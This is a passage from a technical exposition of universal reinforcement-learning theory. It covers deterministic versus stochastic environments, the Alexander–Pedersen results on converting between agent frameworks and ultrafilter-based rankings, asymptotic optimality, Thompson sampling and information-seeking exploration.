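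The equivalence holds only between the two *families* of priors. If we keep the same universal machine and give each probability law the weight 2^(−K), the two priors agree only up to a constant factor, as *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* makes clear. A constant factor matters little for predicting a sequence, but it can change which action is best, as the three ledges and the dogmatic priors of Leike and Hutter showed. The two formulas for AIXI may therefore define different agents, although both can handle randomness.

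### Using the same seeds for every policy

Ng and Jordan turned the rewriting into a practical method for finding good policies. They draw a set of seeds, run each candidate policy on all of them, and average the results. Because the seeds stay the same, each policy's estimated value is a fixed number, and an ordinary optimisation algorithm can search for the policy with the highest estimate.

Hindsight optimisation, the planning method of Yoon and his co-authors, also samples random outcomes in advance, but it finds a separate best plan for each sampled future, so it plans as if the agent knew how the coin would land. PEGASUS avoids this mistake by looking for one policy that does well on average over all the seeds, without access to the upcoming random numbers.

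Ng and Jordan tested the method on a simulated bicycle that had to reach a goal a kilometre away, with random disturbances to the rider's balance. They used only 30 seeds. They ran the search ten times and tested each resulting policy on 50 rides. In the worst of these 500 rides, the bicycle travelled about 1.07 km to reach the goal. With policies from earlier work, it had travelled about 7 km, or about 1.7 km in the single best trial.

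There are usually many ways to turn random numbers into outcomes with the same probabilities, and the choice can affect how well the rewriting works. In a small maze where moves went in a random direction 20% of the time, Ng and Jordan scrambled the random numbers before using them. This didn't change any probabilities, but the policies they found were slightly worse.

Ng and Jordan also constructed an extreme case in which an agent has infinitely many actions, each of which gives a reward of 1 or −1 with equal probability. Each action has its own set of random numbers on which it gives −1. They chose these sets so that for any finite number of seeds, some action gives 1 on all of them. The method estimates that action's value as 1, although its true value is 0. If all the actions gave −1 on the same half of the numbers, the estimates would become accurate as the number of seeds grew.

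### Ten coin guesses

The rewriting preserves the value of every policy, but not the value of the best policy. Suppose an agent guesses the results of ten fair coin tosses, one at a time, and gets 1 for each correct guess. Every policy that always guesses has an expected total of 5, so the highest value in this environment is 5.

If we fix the tosses in advance, we get 1,024 deterministic environments, each with a weight of 1/1,024. The best policy for each environment guesses all ten of its results correctly and earns 10, but our agent still earns 5 on average.

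The agent's expected regret (its shortfall against the best policy) is 0 if the true environment is a fair coin and 5 if it is one of the 1,024 lists. The agent's behaviour, observations and rewards are the same in either case.

The difference between the two regrets is

Σ w(d) max V(π, d) − max Σ w(d) V(π, d)

where each maximum is over policies. The first term allows a different policy for each seed, while the second requires one policy for all of them. Decision theorists call this difference the *value of perfect information*. It is the most that an agent maximising expected reward should pay to see the seed before it starts. It is never negative, and it is 5 for the ten guesses. For a single crossing at q = 0.2, an agent that knew whether the ledge would hold could expect 9.4, compared with 8 for one that does not, so the information is worth 1.4.

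The value of perfect information is the same for every policy, so rewriting the random environment as deterministic ones raises every policy's expected regret by the same amount and does not change their order. An agent that skips four of the ten guesses has an expected regret of 2 in the random environment and 7 across the deterministic ones. In both cases, this is 2 more than the expected regret of an agent that never skips.

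It does matter if we require regret to be small. Any policy that does not randomise gets all ten guesses wrong on one of the lists. Randomising can even out the regret, but no policy can get it below 5 on every list, since the average over the lists is at least 5. If we called an agent competent only when its regret was below 5 in every deterministic environment, no agent would qualify, not even one that plays the coin game perfectly.

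General theorems about learning in deterministic environments do not help here. *Universal Learning Theory* (Hutter, 2011) shows that a majority vote among N deterministic hypotheses makes at most log₂ N errors if one of them is true. With 1,024 lists, the limit is ten errors, so the theorem allows all ten guesses to be wrong.

The same issue comes up in research on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain payoffs. In *Non-Stationary Latent Auto-Regressive Bandits* (2024), the payoffs depend on a hidden process that changes partly at random. The standard measure of regret would compare the agent with an oracle that sees this process. The paper calls this comparison unfair and proves that even an agent that knows all the true parameters may choose wrongly, because it cannot see the noise. *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits* (2023) shows that when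 the oracle knows a hidden variable at every step, an optimal agent's regret can keep growing in proportion to time, even if the bandit hardly changes. Likewise, in the coin game, an agent with nothing left to learn has an expected regret of 500 after 1,000 guesses when compared with someone who knows the list.

Regret can also depend on which seeds we choose. Suppose an agent opens one of two boxes, each of which contains a prize worth 1 with probability one half. Either choice has an expected value of 0.5. If one coin toss fills both boxes or neither, knowing the seed doesn't help, and the expected regret is 0. If the toss decides which one box gets the prize, the expected regret is 0.5. If each box has its own toss, at least one box contains a prize three quarters of the time, so the expected regret is 0.25. The agent opens only one box, so its observations have the same probabilities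 in all three cases, and it can never tell from them which case is correct.

### Worlds that no program can print

Over a fixed number of steps, every seed for the coin game is a finite list, and some program prints it. But if the tosses go on forever, a fair coin produces, with probability 1, a sequence that no program can print. This is because all programs can be put in a numbered list, so the endless sequences they print can be too. The coin produces each of these sequences with probability 0, and the sum of these zeros is still 0. A class of computable deterministic environments therefore leaves out almost every seed of a world where the tosses never end.

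A mixture of computable sequences can still predict such a world well. For each n, the mixture includes the 2ⁿ sequences that start with n arbitrary tosses and continue with heads forever. Each group has a total weight of 1/(n(n + 1)), divided equally among its sequences, so the weights of all the groups add up to 1. After 100 tosses, the last of which was tails, this mixture gives heads a probability of about 0.505 on the next toss, because most of the remaining weight is on sequences whose arbitrary part has not ended, and half of these continue with heads.

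The mixture predicts poorly only after a long run of heads, because such a run fits the sequences that have switched to endless heads. For example, if the first 100 tosses end with exactly seven heads in a row, the mixture gives an eighth head a probability of 0.87. Such runs are rare enough that the expected squared errors over the first million tosses add up to less than 14.

The universal mixture has a stronger guarantee, which Ray Solomonoff proved in 1978. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, explain that for any computable probability law μ, the total expected squared error stays below K(μ) ln 2 plus a constant, however long the sequence. If the coin law takes 20 bits, the bound is about 14 plus the constant. Every program of the form "20 bits followed by a list" eventually makes a wrong prediction or runs out of results, but the proportions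 among the remaining programs keep giving good predictions.

This mixture is not quite a mixture of computable sequences. Its weights are the probabilities of producing each program by tossing a coin for every bit, and the machine can go on reading new random bits forever. Over an endless future, its parts are therefore endless strings of input, almost none of which a program could print. No weighting of computable sequences could match a fair coin exactly, because some sequence would have to have a positive weight, whereas the coin gives each endless sequence a probability of 0. Hutter's statement that noisy environments are mixtures of deterministic ones is thus exact for computable parts only over a finite number of steps. (Hutter's formula for AIXI does assume a finite lifetime.)

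With discounting, this gap has little effect on comparisons of value. Rewards after the first few thousand steps may hardly count, so we can replace an uncomputable seed with a computable one that agrees with it up to that point. A policy that is at least as good as another in every computable deterministic environment is therefore at least as good in every stochastic one. The replacement does not work for asymptotic optimality, which concerns only what happens in the long run. Even if an agent eventually becomes optimal in every computable deterministic environment, that alone does not guarantee that it ever does well in an environment that stays random forever.

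## Whether deterministic and random frameworks rank agents alike

Replacing a random environment with deterministic ones usually takes many, one for each seed. In *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning*, first posted in 2021 and rewritten for a conference in 2025, Alexander and Pedersen study a stricter conversion between versions of reinforcement learning. Each agent and each environment must convert to a single counterpart, and a better agent must still be better after the conversion. Their main result is that this is often impossible when the two versions differ in what they allow to be random.

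### Four frameworks

They define a *framework* as a set of agents, a set of environments, and a value V(π, μ) for every agent π and environment μ. They compare four frameworks, which differ only in whether the agents, the environments, both or neither may randomise. The abbreviations below put the agents first, so DS has deterministic agents and stochastic environments.

| | Deterministic environments | Stochastic environments |
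|---|---|---|
| Deterministic agents | DD | DS |
| Stochastic agents | SD | SS |

All four frameworks have finitely many actions and finitely many possible responses. Every reward is an integer, and the possible rewards include 0 and 1. The value is the expected undiscounted total reward, and the frameworks include only environments where this total converges whatever the agent does. The mountain qualifies if the agent crosses once and gets no reward afterwards.

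### What counts as a conversion

Suppose a laboratory builds agents for one framework, and a factory wants to use them in environments from another. The factory has to wrap each agent π in extra code so that the resulting agent π′ can run in the factory's framework. If the laboratory then announces an agent that outperforms its earlier ones, the factory would like the wrapped version to outperform the earlier wrapped agents too.

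To the agent inside the wrapper, the factory's environment μ looks like some environment μ′ from the laboratory's framework. A *transformation* therefore converts agents from the laboratory's framework to the factory's, and environments the other way. It has to be *faithful*, which means that for any two laboratory agents π and ρ and any factory environment μ,

V(π′, μ) < V(ρ′, μ) if and only if V(π, μ′) < V(ρ, μ′)

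Two other conditions rule out trivial conversions. At least two converted agents must have different values in the same environment, and at least one converted agent must have different values in two environments.

For example, suppose the laboratory allows all integer rewards and the factory allows only even ones. The wrapper can halve each reward before passing it to the agent, so μ′ is μ with its rewards halved. This halves every value, so the order of the agents stays the same.

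### Ranking agents by vote

Faithfulness concerns one environment at a time, so ranking agents overall requires a way to combine environments. Alexander and Pedersen could not prove results of this kind for the Legg–Hutter measure, because its infinite sum and uncomputable weights are hard to work with. They instead use a method from *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) that treats environments as voters. Each environment votes for the agent with the higher value in it, or for a tie if the values are equal.

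Ranking pairs of agents by which one scores higher in more environments can produce a cycle. Suppose agent A scores 1, 2 and 3 in three environments, B scores 2, 3 and 1, and C scores 3, 1 and 2. Then B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C, each in two of the three environments.

Alexander avoids circles by deciding in advance which sets of environments count as majorities. The choice has to satisfy four axioms:

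- The empty set is not a majority.
- A majority is still a majority if we add more environments to it.
- If a set is not a majority, then the environments outside it are a majority.
- The environments that two majorities have in common are also a majority.

The last axiom rules out circular rankings. If one majority ranks B above A and another ranks C above B, the environments in both majorities rank C above A, and these environments also form a majority. Mathematicians call a collection of sets that satisfies these axioms an *ultrafilter*.

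The last axiom is strange for ordinary elections. With three voters, if voters 1 and 2 are a majority and voters 2 and 3 are a majority, then voter 2 alone is a majority and decides every election. Every ultrafilter on a finite set of voters has such a dictator, a fact closely related to Arrow's impossibility theorem in economics. With infinitely many voters, there are also *free* ultrafilters, which have no dictator, though logicians have proved that nobody can exhibit one. Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann showed in 1972 that ultrafilters are the only way to decide elections with infinitely many voters if we keep Arrow's other conditions.

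A single deterministic environment would be a bad dictator because, as Alexander points out, every agent would count as exactly as intelligent as some fixed plan. This is because a fixed plan can earn whatever a deterministic agent earns in that environment. The same is not true of a single stochastic environment such as the ten coloured rooms described earlier, where no fixed plan does as well as an agent that uses its observations.

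Alexander and Pedersen prove that a transformation preserves rankings made by ultrafilters. Given an ultrafilter on the factory's environments, we can call a set of laboratory environments a majority if the factory environments that convert into it are a majority. By faithfulness, the original agents π and ρ get the same votes in μ′ as the converted agents π′ and ρ′ get in μ. So π′ ranks at least as high as ρ′ in the factory if and only if π ranks at least as high as ρ in the laboratory.

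### Which frameworks convert

Among four frameworks there are twelve possible conversions. Alexander and Pedersen find that five exist and seven do not:

| From | To DD | To DS | To SD | To SS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DD | – | No | Yes | No |
| DS | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| SD | No | No | – | No |
| SS | No | No | Yes | – |

The five conversions that exist leave everything unchanged and treat deterministic agents and environments as special cases of stochastic ones. For example, an agent from SS already works in every stochastic environment, so it can run as it is in the deterministic environments of SD. This works whenever the destination framework has at least the same agents and no additional environments. DS therefore converts to all the other frameworks, and all the others convert to SD.

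No two frameworks convert in both directions, so by this test no two are equivalent. Agents made for stochastic environments can be used in deterministic ones, but by the theorem, no faithful conversion exists in the other direction.

### Why integer totals get in the way

The proof that SS does not convert to DD mixes agents. If there were a transformation, some environment μ in DD would have to distinguish two converted agents, so μ′ would distinguish the originals. For example, μ′ could be the environment where the ledge always holds, with one agent taking the ledge and getting 10 and the other taking the road and getting 7.

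SS also contains agents that toss a weighted coin at the start and then behave like one of these two. If the agent takes the ledge with probability p, its value is 7 + 3p. Setting p to 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and so on gives an infinite sequence of agents, each better than the one before and all worse than the agent with p = 1/2.

The converted agents must have the same order in μ. But nothing is random in DD and all rewards are integers, so every total is an integer. An infinite increasing sequence of integers eventually exceeds any given number, so the totals cannot all stay below that of the agent converted from p = 1/2. The transformation therefore cannot exist.

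For the conversion from DD to SS, Alexander and Pedersen mix environments instead. An agent that always takes the ledge has value 10(1 − q). As q falls through 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on, this value rises through 2.5, 3.75, 4.375 and so on, but stays below the 5 it reaches at q = 1/2. Each of these ledges would have to correspond to a deterministic environment with an integer total, and the totals would have to be in the same order as the values, which is again impossible. The other five results follow by combining conversions. For example, if SD converted to DD, then SS could convert to DD by way of SD.

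This is consistent with rewriting random environments as deterministic ones. The ledge at q = 1/2 is still an average of one ledge that gives a reward of 10 and another that gives 0. An average can take a value that neither of its parts has, whereas a transformation must match each random environment with a single deterministic one.

### A loophole in the definition

The proof for DD to SS has a gap. It compares the same agent's values in different environments, but faithfulness only covers comparisons between different agents in the same environment. Under the definition as printed, a transformation from DD to SS does exist, although it is useless.

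In these frameworks, the environment responds once before the agent acts. The construction fixes one opening response with no reward, and two actions, a and b. It converts each agent that would answer this opening with a into the agent that always does a, and every other agent into the one that always does b. For each stochastic environment μ, there is a deterministic environment μ′ that starts with the chosen opening and gives at most one reward. If "always a" has a higher value than "always b" in μ, then μ′ gives a reward of 1 for answering with a. If it has a lower value, μ′ gives 1 for any answer other than a, and if they tie, μ′ gives nothing. Any two agents then compare in μ′ the same way their converted versions compare in μ.

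This transformation discards nearly everything about the agents. It also converts all the factory's environments into only three, so one of the three becomes a dictator and ranks the laboratory's agents by their first action or not at all. An earlier version of the paper, also by Alexander and Pedersen, ruled out this transformation by requiring that no finite set of a converted agent's decisions determine all the others.

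We can also repair the theorem by extending faithfulness to pairs of environments:

V(π′, μ) < V(ρ′, ν) if and only if V(π, μ′) < V(ρ, ν′)

Under this stronger condition, the five simple conversions still qualify because they do not change any values, and the seven impossibility proofs work. But votes do not depend on the condition, since values in one environment do not affect another environment's vote.

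Without the repair, eight of the twelve conversions exist. The trick above also converts DD to DS, and a version that does a or b with the same probabilities as the original agent's first answer converts SD to SS. The four conversions from stochastic agents to deterministic agents are still impossible. So the definition as printed separates frameworks only by whether agents can randomise, and the stronger condition is needed to separate them by type of environment.

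### How far the result reaches

Alexander and Pedersen describe the integer rewards as critical to some of their proofs, and leave open whether the theorem holds for rational rewards (fractions). It does hold if there are finitely many responses, as in their frameworks, because there are then finitely many different rewards, and any finite list of fractions has a common denominator. If the rewards are 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 1, for example, every total is a multiple of 1/6, and the proof works as before. The question is still open if there can be infinitely many different rewards.

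Discounting is a more serious limitation. With γ = 1/2 and rewards of 0 or 1, a deterministic environment can produce any total from 0 to 2, because the sequence of rewards works like the digits of a binary number. The proof relies on gaps between the possible totals, so it fails here, though a conversion may still be impossible.

The theorem also does not imply that rankings differ wherever a transformation is missing. A transformation is sufficient for preserving rankings by vote, but Alexander and Pedersen do not show that it is necessary. They conclude only that the four frameworks might all be non-equivalent.

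We can get a firmer answer by keeping the agents the same and asking whether deterministic environments can produce every ranking that stochastic environments can. In an environment with just one of the coloured rooms, the left door is correct if the room is red and the right door is correct if it is blue. One agent always goes left, another always goes right, and a third chooses the correct door by colour. If the correct door gives a reward of 1 and the colours are equally likely, the agents' values are 1/2, 1/2 and 1.

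In any deterministic environment, the agent that looks always gets the same first observation, and after that it behaves exactly like "always left" or exactly like "always right". This divides the deterministic environments into two groups, and by the third axiom one of them is a majority. The agent that looks therefore ties with one of the other two agents in any vote decided by an ultrafilter. Alexander proves this more generally for any "team", an agent that decides from its observations which of two other agents to imitate.

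In a vote among stochastic environments, the agent that looks can rank above both of the others. For instance, suppose the voters are all the rooms that are red with probability p, for every fraction p strictly between 0 and 1. Every room votes for the agent that looks, so that agent wins under any ultrafilter on these rooms. No vote among deterministic environments can produce this ranking.

Voting causes the problem, not the deterministic environments themselves. The three agents average 1/2, 1/2 and 1 over an equal mixture of the red and blue rooms, as they do in the random room.

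### Votes and averages

Votes also don't reflect how much an agent wins by. Suppose an environment has three equally likely seeds. One agent scores 1, 1 and 0 on them, and another scores 0, 0 and 3. If each seed counts as one vote, the first agent wins two to one. But the second agent has the higher mean score (1 versus 2/3), so it wins if the random environment as a whole counts as a single vote.

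(This is an ordinary majority vote. An ultrafilter on three seeds has a dictator, so the result would depend on which seed it was. If we repeat the three seeds endlessly to get infinitely many voters, exactly one of the three groups is a majority under any ultrafilter, and it outvotes the other two.)

Alexander compares this to Elo ratings in chess, which count wins, draws and losses but not how one-sided a game was. The main defence is that the size of a reward is arbitrary. Any deterministic environment has an otherwise identical counterpart with rewards 10,000 times larger, and another with rewards 100,000 times smaller.

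This argument is reasonable for unrelated environments, which have no common unit of reward, but much weaker for the seeds of one random environment. The 3 on the last seed is in the same units as the 1 on the others, and multiplying the rewards on only one seed would produce a different random environment. Voting is therefore a poor way to combine seeds, even if it is sensible for unrelated tasks.

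Ignoring the size of a win does have advantages. Suppose a team of A and B imitates A when the first observation is an even number and B when it is odd, and a team of C and D does the same. Alexander proves that if A ranks above C and B ranks above D by vote, then the first team ranks above the second. Averages do not guarantee this, as we can see if even and odd first observations are equally common:

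| Agent | Score if even | Score if odd | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 9 | 6.5 |
| C | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 9 | 4 | 6.5 |
| D | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Team of A and B | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Team of C and D | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A and B, the members of the first team, have better averages than their counterparts C and D, but their team does worse in every environment because it uses each member where that member is weaker. By vote, A could rank above C only if the odd environments were a majority, and B could rank above D only if the even ones were, so a vote cannot rank both A above C and B above D.

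Voting also avoids the choice of reference machine, which affects the Legg–Hutter measure. Alexander also objects that an agent's score under that measure comes almost entirely from environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex. But voting requires choosing an ultrafilter, and different ultrafilters can rank the same two agents in opposite orders.

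Alexander sees this as an advantage because one parameter replaces many separate choices, such as how much to discount the future or how much risk to accept. For example, an agent can be compared with a copy of itself that stops as soon as its total reward reaches 1. If rewards are never negative and stopping gives no further reward, the copy can never rank higher. If later penalties are possible, either may rank higher, depending on the ultrafilter. However, nobody can exhibit a free ultrafilter, so the choice can never be made explicit.

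### Whether real numbers are too coarse

Alexander and Pedersen argued in *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence* (2024) that even the real numbers may be too coarse to measure intelligence. Their example is a "Garden of Eden", a deterministic environment with one forbidden action. The agent gets a reward of 1 at the start and loses it the first time it takes the forbidden action. All other rewards are 0.

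Suppose one agent takes the forbidden action with probability 1% at each step, and another does so with probability 99%. After n steps, their expected totals are 0.99ⁿ and 0.01ⁿ. After 100 steps, the first agent has a 37% chance of having kept its reward, while the second agent's chance is 1 in 10²⁰⁰. But both expected totals approach 0 as n grows, so both agents have a value of 0 over an endless future.

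Alexander and Pedersen then construct a universal machine for which the Legg–Hutter scores of these agents depend only on the garden. They allow negative rewards, so every environment has a mirror image in which all rewards have the opposite sign. Neither agent's actions depend on rewards, so its total in the mirror image is minus its total in the original. If both environments have the same complexity, their contributions cancel. On this machine, that happens for every pair except the garden and its mirror image, which have complexities of 1 and 2 bits. The score is therefore (1/2 − 1/4)V, where V is the agent's value in the garden, and this is 0 for both agents.

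Alexander and Pedersen solve this by measuring intelligence with *hyperreal* numbers, which include infinitesimals, positive numbers smaller than every positive real number. Mathematicians call number systems with infinitesimals non-Archimedean. Each hyperreal is defined by an endless sequence of real numbers. To compare two hyperreals, a free ultrafilter determines which sets of positions in the sequences count as a majority, and the larger hyperreal is the one whose sequence has the larger number at a majority of positions. An agent's score is the hyperreal defined by the sequence of its Legg–Hutter scores after more and more steps.

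The first agent's sequence is 0.99ⁿ/4 and the second's is 0.01ⁿ/4. The first is larger at every position after the start, so the more careful agent scores higher under any free ultrafilter. Both scores are infinitesimal. Alexander and Pedersen prove that the new score is infinitely close to the old one if the expected total in every environment stays between −1 and 1, both at every step and in the long run. The new score therefore only breaks ties. It breaks some of them arbitrarily. If two agents' scores approach the same limit but one is ahead at odd steps and the other at even steps, the ranking depends on whether the odd or the even steps form a majority under the ultrafilter.

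Each agent will eventually take the forbidden action with probability 1, but Alexander and Pedersen argue that the difference between them still matters because nobody runs an agent forever, and the first agent is clearly better over any finite run. Their universal machine is very contrived. They conjecture that ordinary machines lead to similar paradoxes, but cannot give an example because the infinite sum is too hard to calculate.

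They acknowledge that discounting would also remove the paradox. With γ = 0.95, for example, the two agents have values of about 0.84 and 0.05 in the garden, so real numbers are enough to tell them apart. They keep the undiscounted total because Legg and Hutter chose not to discount.

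## Learning an environment that is not known in advance

An agent that does not know its environment has to learn about it from observations, which are much stronger evidence if the environment is deterministic.

Suppose a lever either pays every time or pays 90% of the time, and the agent considers both equally likely. A single failure rules out the first possibility, but no sequence of outcomes can rule out the second. Each success only multiplies the odds that the lever always pays by 1/0.9, so those odds are about 10 to 1 after 22 successes in a row and about 100 to 1 after 44.

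When an agent is comparing two deterministic hypotheses about its environment, the first observation on which they differ rules one of them out. If both hypotheses involve chance, the agent has to accumulate evidence gradually. For example, it needs about 125 pulls on average to establish, at odds of 100 to 1, that a lever pays out 90% of the time rather than 80%.

### Optimistic agents

*Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) describes a learning agent for both deterministic and stochastic environments. The agent starts with a finite list of environments that includes the true one. It picks the environment whose best policy has the highest value, and follows that policy.

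For example, suppose a safe lever always gives a reward of 0.5, and an untried lever gives either always 1 or always 0. The optimistic agent pulls the untried lever. If the reward is 1, the agent has found the best policy. If it is 0, the agent rules out the hypothesis that this lever gives 1 and switches to the safe lever.

In a deterministic environment, the agent keeps its hypothesis until an observation contradicts it. Each contradiction removes at least one environment, so a list of N environments allows at most N − 1 contradictions. After the last contradiction, the agent receives exactly the rewards its hypothesis predicts. These rewards are worth at least as much as those the best policy could earn in the true environment, so the agent acts optimally from then on, even if its hypothesis is wrong about actions it never tries.

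Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, also limit the number of steps at which the agent's remaining value is more than ε below the best possible. There are at most

(N − 1) × ln(1 / (ε(1 − γ))) / (1 − γ)

such steps. With ten environments, γ = 0.95 and ε = 1 (out of a maximum value of 20), that is 539 steps.

In a stochastic class, a wrong environment may never give the observed history a probability of zero, so the agent can't wait for a contradiction to rule it out. The agent drops an environment when the probability it gave to the history falls to a fraction z of the highest probability given by any environment on the list. With z = 0.01, the agent drops "pays 90% of the time" after 44 straight successes. If the lever really does pay 90% of the time, there is about a 1% chance that the first 44 pulls all succeed and the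 agent drops the true environment.

The guarantee is correspondingly weaker. With probability at least 1 − z(N − 1), the agent's value eventually stays within any chosen ε of the best possible value. This allows for failure, ensures only near-optimality and sets no limit on how long learning takes.

Sunehag and Hutter prove a limit on the number of errors made by a variant of the agent that maximizes only the next reward. In a class of N stochastic environments, it makes errors larger than ε on at most about N/ε² steps, times logarithmic factors. In a deterministic class of the same size, it makes at most N − 1 errors, whatever ε is. For ten environments and ε = 0.1, the limit is in the thousands in the stochastic case and 9 in the deterministic case. The stochastic limit depends on ε² because detecting a difference of ε between two averages takes about 1/ε² trials.

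Both limits grow with the length of the list, which can be very long. If each environment repeats a fixed string of 20 binary digits as its observation, there are 1,048,576 possible environments. Sunehag and Hutter shorten learning in the deterministic case by breaking environments into "laws", each of which predicts part of an observation. This example needs 40 laws, two for each digit. A contradiction removes every environment that uses the refuted law, so the agent can meet at most 20 contradictions.

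### Optimality in the long run

A general-purpose agent cannot start from a short list of possible environments. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) asked what a learner can achieve if the environment may be any computable one. They considered only deterministic environments, for simplicity and because they found the results interesting enough.

They define two standards. Let V(π, hₜ) be the value of policy π in the true environment from history hₜ onwards, and V*(hₜ) the highest value that any policy could achieve from there. Both are rescaled so that a reward of 1 at every remaining step has a value of 1. Without the rescaling, discounting would shrink every late shortfall to zero. A policy is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment of the class,

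V*(hₜ) − V(π, hₜ) → 0 as t → ∞

An agent is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average of this shortfall over the first n steps goes to zero as n grows. Such an agent may make serious mistakes forever, as long as they take up a vanishing fraction of its time. An agent that pulls a bad lever only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on makes 20 mistakes in the first million steps, so it can meet the weak standard, though not the strong one.

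Lattimore and Hutter proved that if the discount function is computable, no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal for all deterministic computable environments. Their proof uses two actions, up and down. In one environment, up always gives a reward of 1/2 and down always gives 0. Suppose γ = 0.95, so that the next six steps have just over a quarter of the total discount weight. If the agent starts a run of six downs, its remaining value is at most 0.37, compared with 0.5 for going up. A strongly asymptotically optimal policy can therefore start only finitely many such runs, so after some step T it never chooses down six times in a row.

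A second environment is the same until step T. After that, once the agent has pressed down six times in a row, the sixth press and every later press of down give a reward of 1. Always pressing down is then worth 0.77. An agent following the policy never discovers this, because its experience is the same as in the first environment. The policy's value therefore stays at 0.5 or less, at least 0.25 below the value of always pressing down.

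No computable policy is even weakly optimal. Given the program of any computable policy, we can write an environment that calculates the policy's next action and gives a reward of 1 for any other action. The policy then gets a reward of 0 at every step, although another action would have given it 1.

For some discount functions, allowing the agent to be incomputable does not help either. If the reward at step k has weight 1/(k(k + 1)), half of the remaining weight at step t falls on the next t steps, so the agent plans about as many steps ahead as it has already taken. An environment can then require a run of down actions as long as the agent's entire history before it gives a reward. If the agent keeps making such runs, it spends too much of its time on them to be optimal even on average, but if it stops, it misses the reward.

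With ordinary discounting by a constant γ, Lattimore and Hutter found a weakly optimal agent. It goes through a list of all deterministic computable environments and acts as if it were in the first one that fits its history. It also explores in bursts of random actions. A burst begins at step k with probability 1/k and lasts about ln k steps, so on average the agent spends only about a hundred of its first million steps exploring.

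The true environment is on the list, so the agent changes its model only finitely many times. If the final model kept leading to bad decisions, infinitely many bursts would begin when better behaviour was available. Each burst has a fixed chance of following the truly best policy for long enough to contradict the model. Eventually one would do so, and the model would not be final.

No computer can run this agent, partly because no algorithm can find the first environment that fits. The proof also depends on contradictions, and Lattimore and Hutter warn that it may not extend to stochastic environments. The impossibility results still hold when stochastic environments are added to the class, because the deterministic environments on which a policy fails remain in it.

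Lattimore and Hutter define a policy as a function from histories to actions, so the policies in these results do not randomise. (They describe their weakly optimal agent as essentially stochastic, but explain how to replace its random draws with a fixed sequence that no program can print.) The proof about up and down depends on the policy not randomising, because if neither the agent nor the environment involves chance, T is a definite number that we can write into the second environment's program.

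### Why AIXI stops exploring

Hutter conjectured that AIXI, the agent that maximises expected reward under the universal prior, was weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable stochastic environments. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010, and his disproof also holds for deterministic computable environments. Lattimore and Hutter explain that the proof relies mainly on the fact that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

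We can see why with the two levers. The safe lever gives a reward of 0.5 each time, and the untried lever gives either 1 every time or nothing. With γ = 0.95, an agent that pulls the untried lever once loses 0.5 if it gives nothing, and gains 10 over its future if it gives 1. The pull is worthwhile only if the agent assigns the good hypothesis a probability above 1/21, or about 4.8%. An agent that starts at 4% never pulls the untried lever, so it learns nothing about it and stays at 4%.

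This choice maximises expected reward given the agent's beliefs. It fails the asymptotic standard because that standard requires success in every environment, including one the agent considers unlikely. Sunehag and Hutter note that this can happen even in a finite class of deterministic environments that all have positive weight.

*Thompson sampling*, a method from the 1930s, avoids this problem of low expectations. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. In the lever example, the agent has a 4% chance of drawing the good hypothesis each time, so it will eventually test the lever.

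In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016), Leike, Lattimore and colleagues prove that the expected shortfall of the Thompson sampling agent goes to zero in every environment of any countable class, deterministic or stochastic. They call this asymptotic optimality in mean. They leave open whether the agent is also weakly optimal, and note that neither property implies the other. Later papers nevertheless often describe the agent as weakly optimal.

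Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal, as can be shown with a class of deterministic environments. In these environments, one action gives a reward of 1/2 per step. The agent can test an alternative by taking the other action twice in a row, which brings no reward unless a better path has opened. The path may open after any step k, or never. If it never opens, the agent can never rule out that it will open later, so it keeps drawing environments in which the test looks worthwhile. Halfway through each test, it would be best to turn back, but the agent is committed to taking the other action a second time. With γ = 0.95, its value at that moment is at least 0.024 below the optimal value, and this happens infinitely often.

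The extra exploration can greatly reduce reward. Leike and colleagues describe n + 1 levers, of which the first gives a reward of 1 − ε, one of the others gives 1 and the rest give nothing. With n = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that maximises expected reward always pulls the first lever, and loses 1 over 100 steps compared with always pulling the best lever. Thompson sampling tries about 50 bad levers first and loses about 50. It needs about 5,000 steps to catch up.

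### Noise and information

Another approach is to explore in order to learn, but this requires a measure of learning. Orseau's 2011 knowledge-seeking agents get no reward from the environment and instead seek observations they cannot predict. Their measure is the *entropy* of the next observation, which is the average of −log₂ p over the possible observations, weighted by p, where p is the probability the agent gives to each.

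Entropy works in a deterministic class. Each hypothesis there predicts exactly one observation, so the agent is uncertain about the observation only if its hypotheses disagree, and whatever it then observes will refute some of them. In a stochastic class, part of the uncertainty remains even if the agent knows the environment. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter therefore replaced entropy in 2013 with expected information gain, which measures how much the agent's beliefs about the environment are likely to change:

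information gain = H(e) − Σ w(ν) H(e | ν)

Here H(e) is the entropy of the next observation, w(ν) is the current weight of environment ν, and H(e | ν) is the entropy that would remain if the agent knew it was in ν. In a deterministic class, every H(e | ν) is zero, so the two measures are the same.

Suppose an agent can either toss a coin that it knows to be fair or pull the lever, which pays either always or 90% of the time. The outcome of a toss has an entropy of 1 bit, but the agent learns nothing from it. The outcome of a pull has an entropy of only 0.29 bits, but 0.05 of those bits are information about how often the lever pays. An agent that seeks entropy tosses the coin forever, while one that seeks information pulls the lever.

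Aslanides demonstrates the noisy television problem in a simulated grid with a tile that produces random observations. Agents that seek unlikely observations stay at the tile, while the agent that seeks information ignores it.

The old definition works in the environments it was made for. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), both kinds of agent are strongly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments. This is consistent with the impossibility proof, because the agents value the knowledge they gain and so never have to choose between exploring and collecting a reward. But the entropy-seeking agent fails once there is noise, which could not be seen from its success in deterministic environments.

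### How random exploration escapes the proof

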